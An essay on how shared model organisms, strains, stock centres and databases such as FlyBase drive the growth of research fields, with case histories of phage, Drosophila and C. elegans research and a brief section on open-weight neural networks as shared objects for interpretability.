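# Shared model organisms, instruments and software, and how they start the growth of research fields

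## What shared research systems are and how they could start a field's growth

In 1943 Salvador Luria, at Indiana University, and Max Delbrück, at Vanderbilt University, published a joint study of how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* becomes resistant to bacteriophages ("phages"), the viruses that infect bacteria. They showed that the mutations behind the resistance arise at random, not in response to the virus. Both men used the same strain of *E. coli*. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that biologists have since discovered other defences that bacteria use against phages, and that a different strain might have given results much harder to interpret. In the same decade Delbrück and his colleagues, the "phage group", introduced a standard set of viruses, the T-series. According to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, this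 allowed phage researchers to compare results between laboratories.

The bacterial strain and the T-series are both examples of a shared research system, which is any organism, instrument, dataset, model or software that many independent groups use in the same form. Two laboratories that both study mice do not share a system if one breeds wild-caught mice and the other buys an inbred line. In biology, groups usually share a stock or strain, a population with known genetics that someone keeps alive or frozen and sends to those who ask. A stock centre is an institution that maintains stocks for a whole community and checks them before sending them out.

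A model organism is a species that many laboratories study in standard strains, with shared resources, in the hope that findings hold for other species. The practice is older than the term, which spread in the 1990s with the genome-sequencing projects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large funder of biomedical research, drew up an official list of model organisms, which grew from eight species to thirteen by 2007. Many biologists still use the term loosely for any animal they experiment on.

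The philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, define a model organism more narrowly, as one that people from many disciplines study as a whole organism and with the aim of comparing it with other species. They separate an organism's representational target (the phenomenon under study) from its representational scope (the range of species to which researchers expect the results to apply). For a physiologist who studies breathing in frogs, the target is respiration and the scope might be mammals. Researchers use many laboratory animals to study a single question. Physiologists took up the squid, for example, because its nerve fibre is so large that electrical measurements on it are easy. Philosophers call such species Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh, who held that for many problems there is an animal in which they are most conveniently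 studied. Krogh organisms tend to lack standard strains and lasting infrastructure. Whether one species can represent others is a separate question from whether sharing a species makes a field grow.

### What counts as takeoff

Field takeoff means a lasting rise in the number of independent groups that use one another's results, sustained by the field's own output. A burst of papers that stops when a grant programme ends does not qualify, and neither does a growing share of a shrinking total. For example, *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* includes counts of US National Science Foundation awards for neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. The share that went to genetic model species rose from 17% in 1997 to almost 28% in 2017 because awards for work on other species fell, while the number for genetic model species stayed low and roughly constant.

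Counting papers can also understate a field's progress. Researchers on fission yeast publish about 500 papers a year, a stable figure, but *Model organism databases* reports that the information in each paper, measured by the entries that curators extract from it, has kept rising. A community can keep learning faster without recruiting anyone, which is valuable but does not count as takeoff.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

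Saying that a shared system "made" a field could mean that sharing was necessary for the field's growth, that it was sufficient, or only that it sped up growth that had other causes. Writers can easily argue for the weakest of these claims and then write as if they had shown the strongest. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who wrote in 1963 that the plaque assay, which counts phages by the clear spots they leave in a layer of bacteria, "permitted the extraordinary development of bacterial virus research". "Permitted" implies that the assay was necessary. Stent also ranked it above any other single factor, but the remark by itself offers no comparison that would support either claim.

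The thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, is good evidence that a shared research system is not enough by itself to start a field's growth. Advocates made a strong case for this weed in the 1940s: it is tiny, breeds fast, has many offspring and few chromosomes, and fertilises itself. Geneticists produced many mutants, and communities formed to exchange seeds and information well before the field took off. Yet according to *In defense of funding foundational plant science*, interest continued at a slow but steady pace until molecular biology reached plants. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* reports that for decades very few scientists chose the plant, and maize became the standard organism of plant genetics. Then biologists learned to clone genes, and the thale cress's small genome, only about 135 million DNA letters, became a large advantage.

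The claim that sharing is sufficient for a field to grow is perhaps too easy to refute unless it assumes that the field already has money, methods and interest, since hardly anything is sufficient without them. The claim that sharing is necessary is also ambiguous. Phage workers at first concentrated on the virus T2 and later moved to its close relative T4, so the field did not depend on T2 in particular, but it might still have depended on having some common virus.

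### How sharing could act

Shared research systems most obviously make a field easier to enter. A newcomer who can order a strain, with instructions for keeping it alive, skips the months or years of work that went into making it. The classic example is the early fruit-fly geneticists, who exchanged standard stocks.

Sharing also makes results comparable. When two laboratories study different phages, their results may disagree only because the viruses differ. A common strain rules out that explanation, so the disagreement has to come from the experiment or the interpretation, and researchers can investigate which.

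Once results are comparable, findings about a shared system can accumulate. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar led a collaboration that generated a large collection of T4 mutants, each of which fails to grow under certain conditions, and shared it freely. According to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*, this collection and Seymour Benzer's studies of the fine structure of two T4 genes were the main reasons that attention moved from T2 to T4. The accumulated work on T4 drew in more researchers, and T4's natural advantages over T2, its close relative, had little to do with the shift.

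Finally, a shared system gives newcomers a ready list of problems. Each *Arabidopsis* mutant, for example, was a plant with a visible defect caused by an unidentified gene. The benefit came later, when cloning arrived and geneticists quickly characterised many of the genes. A student who joined then could begin without an original idea.

### A threshold model

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these effects might combine. It is an illustration and not a finding: the numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted them to a real field. Suppose a research group joins a field if

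v + b·s·n > c

where v is the value of working in the field alone, b is the benefit available from each other group, s is the share of the other groups' work that the newcomer can actually use, n is the number of groups already there, and c is the cost of entry. Cheaper entry lowers c. Comparability raises s. Accumulation makes each group's contribution more valuable to the rest, so it raises b, and a list of ready problems probably acts on both v and c. Solving for n, a group joins once the field has more than (c − v)/(b·s) members. With b fixed at 0.2:

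| Situation | v | s | c | Groups needed before others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little sharing | 4 | 0.3 | 10 | more than 100 |
| Full sharing | 4 | 1 | 10 | more than 30 |
| Full sharing and cheaper entry | 4 | 1 | 6 | more than 10 |
| Moderate sharing | 4 | 0.6 | 10 | more than 50 |
| Little sharing, better methods | 7 | 0.3 | 10 | more than 50 |

A field stays small, however good its members are, until it passes the threshold. After that, each group that joins makes the field more attractive to the next.

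The three causal claims describe different conditions in the same model. If only 60 groups in the world have the skills to take part, a field with little sharing can never start growing, because it would need more than 100 members to attract newcomers. Sharing is therefore necessary. With full sharing the field needs more than 30 members, which is possible, but a field of 20 groups that shares everything still will not grow, so sharing is not sufficient. If a new technique raises v to 11, above the cost of entry, every group joins whether or not anyone shares, and sharing could at most make them join sooner.

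The last two rows of the table show that doubling s from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the threshold, and so does raising v from 4 to 7. A historian who knows only that a field of 60 groups suddenly began to grow therefore cannot tell which of the two changes happened.

The model leaves out competition between groups. A rival with the same strain may publish first, so b could be negative for some pairs of groups. It also leaves out crowding. The hundredth group finds fewer easy problems than the tenth, so b should fall as n grows. Groups also differ from one another. A few with low costs or unusual enthusiasm will enter early and bring the field closer to the next group's threshold, so a real takeoff could be more gradual and start from a much smaller core than the table suggests. Raising s also takes work, because somebody has to keep the freezers running, answer letters and persuade colleagues to send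 things before they publish.

### Repertoires

That upkeep is the subject of the most developed account of how research communities form, Ankeny and Leonelli's *Repertoires* (2016). The paper offers an alternative to Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, in which change comes mainly through shifts in theory. A repertoire is the set of skills, materials, norms and infrastructure with which a community works and trains newcomers. The word comes from the performing arts. A jazz repertoire, for example, is a body of songs together with the ability to play them, and it survives even though musicians vary it each time. Ankeny and Leonelli also compare a repertoire to a franchise, because people elsewhere can take over a tested way of organising the work and adapt it to local conditions, though in science usually without a fee or a contract.

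For a model organism, the components include features of the species (size, speed of breeding), the research community (databases, stock centres, a commitment to free exchange, leaders who are good at organising, long-term public money) and the wider setting (intellectual property rules, institutions willing to invest in the research). Ankeny and Leonelli hold that alignment, the ability to fit together the things researchers control and the things they do not, matters more than any single component. For instance, a norm of sharing will not last if each laboratory has to pay for postage and a technician out of its own research budget.

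In *Repertoires*, Leonelli and Ankeny (2015) ask why a few research projects outlast their first funding. Most public research money goes to projects of one to five years, and most of those end without leaving a community behind. They argue that the scientists in the few that last put effort into the material and social arrangements from the start, alongside the research question. One of their cases is the Gene Ontology, a common vocabulary for describing what genes do. In 1998, five people from the yeast, mouse and fly communities who disliked the way databases organised their data were working on it. Small amounts of funding began to arrive from 2000. By 2015 the consortium had a head office at the European Bioinformatics Institute, at least 30 affiliated specialists, and its own training standards and procedures, but it still depended on short-term grants.

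Their contrast case is the mouse. Mouse researchers worked together on the genome and then, by this account, largely went back to their earlier ways of working, because so much mouse research is private and commercial. Leonelli and Ankeny even write that there are no centralised stock centres for mouse strains, a strong claim that should be attributed only to them. Ankeny and Leonelli concede, though, that far more people work on mice than on any other organism. If mouse research really lacks a repertoire, then a very large research effort does not need one. They also say that groups can be stable and productive without one.

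A repertoire might help a research community respond when funding ends, as the case of *Arabidopsis* shows. The National Science Foundation announced that it would end its support for the plant's main database, which had served researchers since 1999. *Arabidopsis bioinformatics resources* describes how the community held workshops, published two white papers (in 2010 and 2012) and planned an international consortium to continue the work. Laboratories that shared only the plant would have had trouble organising this.

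Repertoires also have disadvantages. In the late 1990s, Affymetrix became the main supplier of the chips biologists used to measure gene activity. Its standard formats made results comparable, but later made it awkward for the community to switch to competitors' arguably better chips.

Other scholars have criticised the concept of a repertoire. Dietrich and Crowe (2018), in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, argue that repertoires change one component at a time and that a community can succeed without keeping the same components. Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, objects that the account still describes science from the inside, despite its promise to bring in the rest of society. A more basic worry is that the concept may not work as an explanation, because Ankeny and Leonelli recognise a repertoire partly by its funding streams, conferences, journals and databases,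 which are also signs that a community has already succeeded. Ankeny and Leonelli (2019), in *Repertoires as Blueprints and Frameworks for the Doing of Science*, state that fields emerge when a community adopts a repertoire in a stable, long-term way, and it is hard to see what observation would count against that. The account seems most useful as a list of what has to be in place, and much less useful as evidence about what came first.

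### Why causation is hard to show

Good research systems are shared more and also attract more researchers. A species that breeds quickly in a small container is cheap to post to a colleague, and it is also convenient for scientists who don't get it from a colleague. So one would expect the most widely shared organisms to have the fastest-growing fields even if sharing had no effect on growth.

Funding creates the same problem. An internal NIH study of 2016 found that proposals to work on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that when US funding for particular organisms increased, so did publications. Funders may have caused the growth or may have backed what was already growing, and the same budgets often pay for the stock centres. Timing sometimes helps to separate cause from effect. In neuroethology,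 papers on less standard species began to decline before grants for them did, so the loss of grants cannot have started the decline. More often, several things happen at once. *Assessing the evolution of research topics in a biological field* finds that *Arabidopsis* papers began to rise, relative to plant science as a whole, just as scientists were promoting the plant as a model system in the late 1980s. New molecular methods were making a small genome valuable at the same time.

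Selection bias is also a problem. Historians write about the fly and the worm because those fields succeeded. Planarian flatworms and axolotls have long been common in laboratories, but Ankeny and Leonelli decline to call them model organisms because they lack some features of the most successful species. That definition is defensible, but the resulting list can't be used to show that those features produce success.

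A natural experiment, in which an outside change affects some cases and not others, would help because the two groups can be compared. Changes in access to cell cultures and engineered mice have provided a few such experiments, which are stronger evidence on this question than any number of success stories.

### Neural networks as shared objects

Artificial neural networks have also become shared research systems. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the chain multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 turns inputs of 4 and 1 into 2 − 1 = 1. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, which the unit replaces with 0. The resulting 1 and 0 are activations, the numbers a network computes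 internally while it processes an input. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

Training sets the weights through a huge number of small adjustments that improve the network's output on examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. No programmer chose them individually, so its makers do not know in any detail how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is research that tries to find out by examining the network's internals.

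Outsiders need access to a network's internals to do this research. If the developer publishes the weights (open weights), anyone with a suitable computer can run the network, read its activations and alter them. With a closed model, users outside the company can typically only send in text and get text back, so they can't reach the activations. Developers who publish weights may well keep the training data private. A file of weights has some advantages over a fly as a shared research object. Copies are exact, don't mutate or die, and cost almost nothing to send, so the main barriers to entry are computing power and skill.

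It is less clear that a network can be a model organism in the full sense. Philosophers who consider networks as stand-ins for animal or human minds have noted that networks share no ancestry with animals or humans, which leaves their representational scope vague. One of these philosophers, Hardalupas, classes networks with the Krogh organisms for that reason. The objection is weaker for interpretability research, which mostly aims to learn about other networks, often ones with a similar design and similar training. Researchers can only find out how much weaker by checking whether findings from one network hold in another.

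## The fruit fly: a standard animal and a network for exchanging it

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* was the first standard animal of genetics, and biologists who later standardised other species mostly set up similar systems for exchanging them. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students created the standard fly and its exchange network, at Columbia University until 1928 and afterwards at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, the historian Kohler (1999) argues that the fly, the research and the habit of sharing produced one another. If he is right, people shared partly because the research was going so well, which makes it harder to use the fly as evidence that sharing caused the field to grow.

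### An insect for student projects

In the decade before 1910, biologists kept fruit flies largely for student projects. Anyone could collect them in an orchard in autumn, they stayed active through the winter, and replacing a culture that a beginner had killed cost almost nothing. For the same reasons, few people took the fly seriously as a research animal. The fly can breed in as little as ten days, has up to a thousand offspring and tolerates life in a bottle. Kohler accepts that these were real advantages for genetics but rejects the usual classroom account that Morgan picked the fly for them.

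Morgan was using flies to study evolution. The botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed that a species sometimes enters a "mutating period" in which it varies far more than usual, and Morgan hoped to trigger one by intense selection. He tried for about two years and in January 1910 complained to a colleague that nothing had happened. Several mutants appeared between then and May, the most striking a fly with white eyes. In Morgan's crosses only males showed the trait, and it reappeared in the regular proportions that Gregor Mendel had found in peas. This persuaded Morgan that genes sit on particular chromosomes, the threadlike structures in a cell that parents pass to their offspring. When a dozen or so more mutants turned up in the following months, he dropped nearly everything else.

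Kohler attributes the appearance of mutants at that time, and in Morgan's laboratory, to the size of the experiments. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand. If the rate is three, an experiment with 500 flies has about a 1.5% chance of containing a mutant, while one with 100,000 has about a 95% chance. Morgan's earlier experiments with chemicals had used hundreds of flies at most. His search for a mutating period used far more, and some of the breeding experiments that followed required him to inspect over a hundred thousand.

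William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies to produce mutants, as Morgan did. But Castle only wanted to know whether inbreeding lowered fertility, so he saved time by counting pupae and never inspected large numbers of adults. This is only one comparison, and we can't be sure he bred enough flies, but it suggests that large numbers were not enough unless somebody was also looking for mutants. After Morgan had seen a few dramatic mutants, he began to recognise as mutants flies that he would earlier have dismissed as extreme but normal. Some of the sudden abundance of mutants may therefore have been a change in what people noticed.

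### Crossing-over and the gene map

On 5 May 1912 two of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, both college seniors, began to map the positions of genes on the fly's chromosomes. The method relies on crossing-over. A fly's chromosomes come in pairs, with one of each pair from each parent. When a female makes eggs, paired chromosomes can swap matching segments, which separates two genes on the same chromosome if the swap falls between them. The further apart the genes are, the more often this happens.

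Suppose a female has one chromosome with two mutant genes, A and B, and a partner chromosome with the normal versions of both. A geneticist mates her with a male chosen so that every offspring reveals what it got from its mother, and counts 1,000 offspring:

| Offspring | Number |
|---|---|
| Both mutant traits | 450 |
| Neither trait | 450 |
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 50 |

The last two groups, 100 flies in all, come from eggs in which a swap separated the genes. That is 10% of the total, so the geneticist places A and B 10 map units apart. If a third gene, C, turns out to lie 5 units from B, it could be on either side. A cross between A and C settles the matter: a distance of about 15 units gives the order A–B–C, and about 5 gives A–C–B. (Over longer distances the figures fall short of the true sum, because a second swap can undo the first.)

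If two genes are 10 units apart, a count of 1,000 flies will usually put the distance between about 8 and 12, and a count of 10,000 will usually put it between about 9.4 and 10.6. Gene mapping was new and controversial, and mappers needed precise figures to persuade doubters, so they had good reason to count very large numbers of flies. Larger counts turned up more mutants, and mapping them took more crosses. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses.

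At three mutants per 100,000 flies, a new one turns up about once in every 33,000, so the supply grows only if mapping each mutant takes more flies than that. If mapping one took 10,000 flies, ten mutants would lead to three more, those three to about one, and the supply would run out. At 50,000 flies per mutant, ten would lead to fifteen, and fifteen to more than twenty. These figures are illustrative, but letters from the time fit the second case better. Morgan wrote in early 1911, before the mapping project, that nobody could have foreseen "such a deluge", and a decade later the geneticist Charles Metz expected to be swamped within a month.

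Flies would probably not have had this effect in every kind of research. Before 1912, Morgan's group sorted mutants by organ (eyes, bristles, body colour) and wrote a formula for each, listing which hereditary factors were present or absent. They had to revise the old formulas whenever they found a new mutant. When they mapped genes instead, a new gene just added a point to the map, and the existing points became more useful because there was more to measure against.

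### Building a standard fly

Wild flies were poorly suited to this work because they carry many genes that modify the effects of other genes, and some that kill under certain conditions. In the example above, suppose an unnoticed gene in the stock kills half of the "B only" flies before anyone counts them. The geneticist would find 75 separated flies among 975 survivors and report a distance of 7.7 units instead of 10. Another laboratory with flies from another region might get 10, and critics could then say that mapping worked only at Columbia.

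The group first tried to adjust the figures with correction factors, but this did not work. Using one kind of food, one kind of bottle and fixed procedures for crosses removed much of the variation, but the rest came from the flies' genes. Bridges therefore assembled new chromosomes from pieces of many different stocks, keeping those that gave clean results. This took about a decade, and he kept improving the stocks afterwards. The resulting standard fly had chromosomes that had never existed together in the wild.

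The group kept the flies whose offspring fitted Mendelian theory, so one can't use those flies to show that wild flies fit it equally well. Kohler similarly writes that the aims of Mendelian genetics went into the instrument itself. This selection seems to be less of a problem for the maps. Bridges could discard a stock that behaved erratically, but he had no theory predicting where on the chromosome each gene should lie.

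### The rules of exchange and credit

Kohler uses the phrase "moral economy" for this community's unwritten rules on access to tools, credit and authority over research questions. He took it from the historian E. P. Thompson, who applied it to the principles behind food riots in eighteenth-century England.

Everyone in Morgan's group could use all the fly stocks, and nobody could reserve a line of research. Morgan controlled the grant from the Carnegie Institution but left the daily choice of problems to the people doing the experiments. Sturtevant and Bridges looked after the students, who belonged to the group as a whole.

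In Morgan's group, credit went to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment. People did not have to acknowledge a suggestion they had picked up in conversation, and in a room where everybody talked all day it would have been hard to say whose it was. The rule looked neutral, but it favoured people like Bridges and Sturtevant, who had many ideas and finished things steadily. It did not suit Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, who saw the implications of an idea very quickly but liked grand experiments that took years to prepare. Muller came to believe that many of the group's best ideas had been his and that Morgan had invented the rule to deprive him of the credit.

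The group also sent stocks free of charge to any qualified researcher who asked, including new mutants that nobody had yet published on. Kohler reconstructs the conditions from the letters sent with the flies. Anyone who received stocks had to supply others when asked. Recipients could not normally give cash instead, though stocks for teaching, whose recipients had nothing to send back, gradually came to be sold. Recipients also had to disclose which experiments they planned. This made it difficult to take someone else's problem and then claim not to have known about their work, and it spread news of unfinished work much faster than journals could.

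A researcher could have a problem to himself for a time, but tools belonged to everyone. Users were still supposed to ask before using a stock that someone had built with special skill. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, other fly workers wondered whether they could trust him with more, but it turned out that he had not known the etiquette. When Curt Stern asked Morgan's group to leave him a question that both had begun to study, Sturtevant replied sharply that nobody had copyright on a problem, and Stern let it drop. The only penalty for breaking the rules was exclusion from the exchange, and Kohler knows of no case in which anyone imposed it.

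Kohler's strongest claim for exchange is that it turned mapping from one of several competing approaches into the standard form of genetics. Students could join Morgan's group knowing they would still have access to the flies after they left, and sceptics elsewhere could repeat the crosses themselves. Both arguments are plausible, but no comparable group mapped genes equally well and kept its flies to itself, so we cannot tell from the history how much of the growth came from exchange and how much from the supply of good problems.

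The mutants appeared in 1910. In 1911 and 1912 Morgan could not keep up with the work, so he began sending stocks to biology teachers at small colleges and offered them a doctorate in return for doing part of it. The mapping project started in 1912, and the standard fly took shape over the following decade. Sharing therefore began early enough to have contributed to the takeoff, but it began as a response to the discovery of the mutants.

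### Whether abundance made generosity pay

Kohler argues that the fly group sent its best stocks to potential rivals because mapping produced more problems than the group could ever work on. Hoarding the problems gained nothing, and giving stocks away brought in news, allies and converts. Morgan gave a similar reason in 1917, when he wrote to the head of the Carnegie Institution that he had never liked secrecy, but that the group could perhaps "claim no special virtue", since there were enough flies for all. His account should be read with some caution because he was writing to his patron. In the threshold model, abundance would keep b, the benefit from another group's presence, from turning negative.

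As evidence, he contrasts fly genetics with fields in which one winner takes the reward, such as the hunts for vitamins, hormones, infectious agents and individual genes, where he finds secrecy and races. The fly geneticist George Beadle moved into vitamin research and was disgusted by how people behaved. Beadle's case is useful because he was no less generous than before, but the customs around him were different.

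Kohler's argument works best if it is about an abundance of problems rather than of flies. A vitamin is not scarce once someone has identified it, and neither is a cloned gene, but the chance to be first is scarce. Stern's dispute fits this reading, because two parties wanted the same problem. Sturtevant responded with open competition, but he could risk that more easily than someone whose whole career depended on one discovery.

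Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Vitamins and hormones have medical and commercial value, and Kohler himself links the decline of open exchange among molecular biologists to the biotechnology industry. A later case partly separates the effect of money from that of abundance. Jaffe's *Exelixis Releases Fruit Fly Stocks* reports that the company Exelixis, which had made 29,000 fly strains, gave academic researchers nearly 18,000 of them, covering about half of all known fly genes. For-profit firms still had to buy a licence. Flies were still plentiful, but the terms depended on who wanted them and whether they could pay. Patents on research mice raised a similar issue on a larger scale.

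Kohler also gives several reasons to think Morgan's group was unusual. It was in effect an externally funded research institute inside a university department, where zoologists normally avoided competition by choosing different animals. The grant kept Morgan and his former students together for thirty years, still in the roles of "Boss" and "boys". No group of similar size and talent challenged them for almost twenty-five years, and the habits of exchange changed somewhat when rivals appeared in the 1930s. American biologists of the time already valued mutual aid, especially at the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, where Morgan's group spent its summers. Abundance may well have strengthened a custom that these biologists would have favoured anyway.

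Several rivals to the fruit fly failed. Julian Huxley hoped that the small crustacean *Gammarus* would become a British *Drosophila*, Morgan's American opponents had similar hopes for planarian flatworms, and others tried grasshoppers and fungus gnats. Kohler lists these animals but doesn't compare how freely their users exchanged them. That comparison would be the best test of whether exchange was sufficient for an animal's success. If some users exchanged their animals as readily as the fly workers did and still failed, that would be good evidence that it was not.

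The custom of sharing has outlasted the conditions that produced it. In *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem*, Bilder and Irvine (2017) still describe a "fly worker ethos" of sharing published materials and making tools for general use. They had recently presided over the fly researchers' representative board and are advocates for the field, so their description is partly an appeal to colleagues to continue the practice.

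### A newsletter and the stock centres

As the number of laboratories grew, private letters became a clumsy way to find a stock of flies. In the 1930s Milislav Demerec, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, established the *Drosophila Information Service*, a newsletter that printed preliminary results, addresses and, above all, lists of who kept which flies. Reciprocity had been a courtesy, but a laboratory could receive the newsletter only if it allowed its own list to be published there.

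By then the Caltech laboratory kept nearly six hundred stocks and employed a curator for them. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation was worried about duplication, so in 1941 he had biologists meet in Washington to consider a single centre for the stocks of all species. They rejected the idea, preferring to leave each species with the people who worked on it. After the war the US National Science Foundation (NSF) took over much of the cost, beginning with a grant to Caltech in 1958.

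Bilder and Irvine point out that fly strains, unlike those of many other laboratory species, have to be kept as continuous living cultures. Somebody must move every stock to fresh food about every two weeks, check it for contamination and confirm that its unusual chromosomes have not reverted to normal. In the 1990s several fly collections ran into serious trouble, for different reasons.

The Mid-America Stock Center in Bowling Green, Ohio, lost its federal funding and closed in 1997. Although its flies were in excellent condition, an expert panel of the Genetics Society of America had objected that it held too many old stocks of little current use, had too few active fly laboratories nearby, and had been slow to convert its lists to the names used in FlyBase, the new database of fly genes. The European centre in Umeå, Sweden, converted its lists but had trouble with funding. It relied on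 voluntary subscriptions from national research councils, some of which did not pay, and then the European Commission stopped funding the running costs of such facilities. The staff tried charging laboratories for each stock, but bank fees on so many currencies made this unworkable. Umeå closed in 2000 and sent most of its flies to a new centre in Kyoto.

The US centre for other *Drosophila* species held over 1,500 stocks of about three hundred species, some with very particular diets, and recipients complained that it had sent them the wrong flies. A shared strain makes results comparable only if it is labelled correctly, and researchers can't check most stocks by eye because mutant flies look much alike. The centre survived by moving to Tucson, Arizona, under new management.

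The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University benefited most from these closures and took in many of Mid-America's stocks. Bloomington's founder, Thomas Kaufman, also co-founded FlyBase, and the two teams shared a floor. This gave the centre an advantage in naming that had little to do with the quality of its flies. The NSF and the NIH jointly supported the centre on the condition that it recover some of its costs. Voluntary payments brought in too little, and in the late 1990s the centre began to charge for every stock. Its managers later estimated that a stock needed about six orders a year to pay for itself, and they now regularly publish lists of little-used stocks that they intend to discard.

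| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 59,000 | over 93,000 |
| Reach | 6,800 registered users in 3,300 laboratories, 66 countries | 885 institutions in 46 countries sent flies in the previous year |
| Flies sent out | 217,000 samples in 13,500 shipments | no count given |
| Share of costs met by fees | 75% | about 80% |

The figures for 2016 come from Bilder and Irvine and the later ones from Indiana Public Media's *Inside IU’s elaborate hub of tiny flies making huge scientific impact* (2026). The 66 countries in the earlier figure had registered users, while the 46 in the later one received a shipment in a single year, so the difference does not show that demand shrank. The growth in stocks is not good evidence of a growing field either, since new techniques let the same laboratories make far more strains.

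The Bloomington stock centre inherited 1,675 stocks from Caltech forty years ago. Its strain 145 consists of white-eyed flies descended from those Morgan studied. The centre keeps four vials of every strain in separate places, employs 87 stock workers and costs around $3.5 million a year to run, according to Indiana Public Media. That is about $38 per strain. An NIH grant covers most of what fees do not. Co-director Cale Whitworth argues that robots would miss contaminated cultures, so most of the work is still done by hand.

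Payment has thus replaced reciprocal exchange at the centre of the network, although laboratories still swap flies directly. In 2017 a Berlin group started Drososhare, a website where laboratories could earn credits by sending flies to others. It struggled to recruit participants and closed by November 2018. Some stock centre staff had worried that it would take away the orders that pay for keeping rarely used strains.

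### Who pays for FlyBase

It is harder to charge users for a database. FlyBase collects published research on each fly gene and links it to the stocks that carry mutations in that gene. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, had funded it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University. The grant supplied about 90% of FlyBase's money and paid about sixteen people across four universities, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. In May 2025 the US government cancelled the grant along with Harvard's other federal funding, after accusing the university of failing to confront racial discrimination and antisemitism on campus, though nobody had found fault with the database.

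In a letter to users, FlyBase (2025) put the loss at more than $2 million a year. The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* reported in August that Harvard had paid the staff for a few months, then laid off all eight of its FlyBase employees, about a third of the whole team. The database had served more than 4,000 laboratories. A federal judge struck down the funding freeze in September, but The Harvard Crimson reported that FlyBase had not yet received any of the money.

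Fly researchers responded, though on a modest scale. By October the US teams had raised about $150,000, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. That was less than 8% of one year's lost grant. Larger contributors made up much of the difference. In its October statement, FlyBase (2025) thanked the Wellcome Trust, the Bloomington stock centre and the philanthropists Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb, among others. Together these sources kept the site running for another year.

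By March 2026 the US government had restored the grant for the American teams but ended the part that supported the curators at the University of Cambridge, who read new papers and enter their findings in FlyBase. The grant had paid five of them, according to the university's *Drosophila Genetic Database*, an emergency appeal from 2025. FlyBase (2026) warned that without regular contributions, the database would freeze in its current state and slowly lose its usefulness. Partner projects would suffer too, since many of Virtual Fly Brain's features depend on FlyBase's work, according to that project's *FlyBase Funding* (2026).

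The loss of the Harvard grant would so far be a weak natural experiment, even though its cause had nothing to do with fly research. Laboratories never lost access to FlyBase, which released a new version in June 2026. The FlyBase team also already planned to merge the site by 2028 into the Alliance of Genome Resources, a common database for several model organisms, so any effect of slower curation on fly research would be hard to separate from the effects of the merger.

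The episode does show why it is hard to fund upkeep through goodwill. FlyBase is free to read, so each laboratory can leave the payment to others, whereas Bloomington can refuse to send flies to a laboratory that has not paid. In July 2026 FlyBase was asking laboratories for $250 a year per fly researcher. At that rate, replacing a grant of $2 million would take 8,000 paying researchers, or about two in each of the 4,000 laboratories. The Cambridge curators need only part of that sum each year.

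## The worm C. elegans: shared strains, maps and unpublished results

Sydney Brenner chose the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as a laboratory animal to suit a research plan he already had, whereas biologists took up the fruit fly for student projects and only later found out how much it could do. Brenner was a molecular biologist at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, which belonged to the Medical Research Council, a public funder. By 1963 he thought that his field would soon have solved its classical problems, such as how cells copy and read genes, and he wanted to move on to the development of animals and the nervous system.

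### Choosing the worm

*Worm History*, a web page by the worm researchers of the Hobert Lab, reproduces the proposal that Brenner's laboratory submitted in October 1963. The proposal called for an animal that bred quickly, was small enough to handle in large numbers like bacteria, and had few enough cells to trace every one. The candidate was *C. briggsae*, a close relative of *C. elegans*. It fertilised itself, matured in three and a half days and had only about a thousand cells.

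The worm's simple nervous system was another reason for choosing it, but this seems to have become important to Brenner a little later. In a letter of June 1963, he still had insects in mind for work on the nervous system. By 1974, he was explaining that he had wanted an animal whose whole nervous system he could map, and that the fly's, with about 100,000 nerve cells, was much too large.

Brenner chose from around sixty nematode species, some of them from his own backyard, according to the historian de Chadarevian's *Of Worms and Programmes* (1998). He picked *C. elegans* because it grew better than *C. briggsae* in his laboratory (Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie, *A Transparent Window into Biology*, 2015). Ellsworth Dougherty at Berkeley, who had studied the species since the 1940s, gave him the strain. The choice was partly lucky, because two of the worm's most useful properties, its transparent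 body and its very small genome, played little part in his decision, and researchers exploited them only later.

Self-fertilisation made the genetics much easier. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which produce both sperm and eggs. If a worm has one faulty and one normal copy of a gene, a quarter of its offspring inherit two faulty copies, so a hidden mutation becomes visible without anyone having to choose the parents. Self-fertilisation also halves, in each generation, the share of genes for which a worm carries two different copies. After ten generations, only about 0.1% of the genes that began with two different copies still have them. This takes about five weeks, whereas Bridges had needed about a decade to build a reliable laboratory fly. Worms that can barely move can still reproduce, which helped in studying damaged nervous systems. Rare males allow researchers to cross one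 strain with another.

Two strains from different places differ from each other even after each has become uniform. Brenner therefore started his stocks, which he labelled N2, from the offspring of a single hermaphrodite and produced all his mutants from them.

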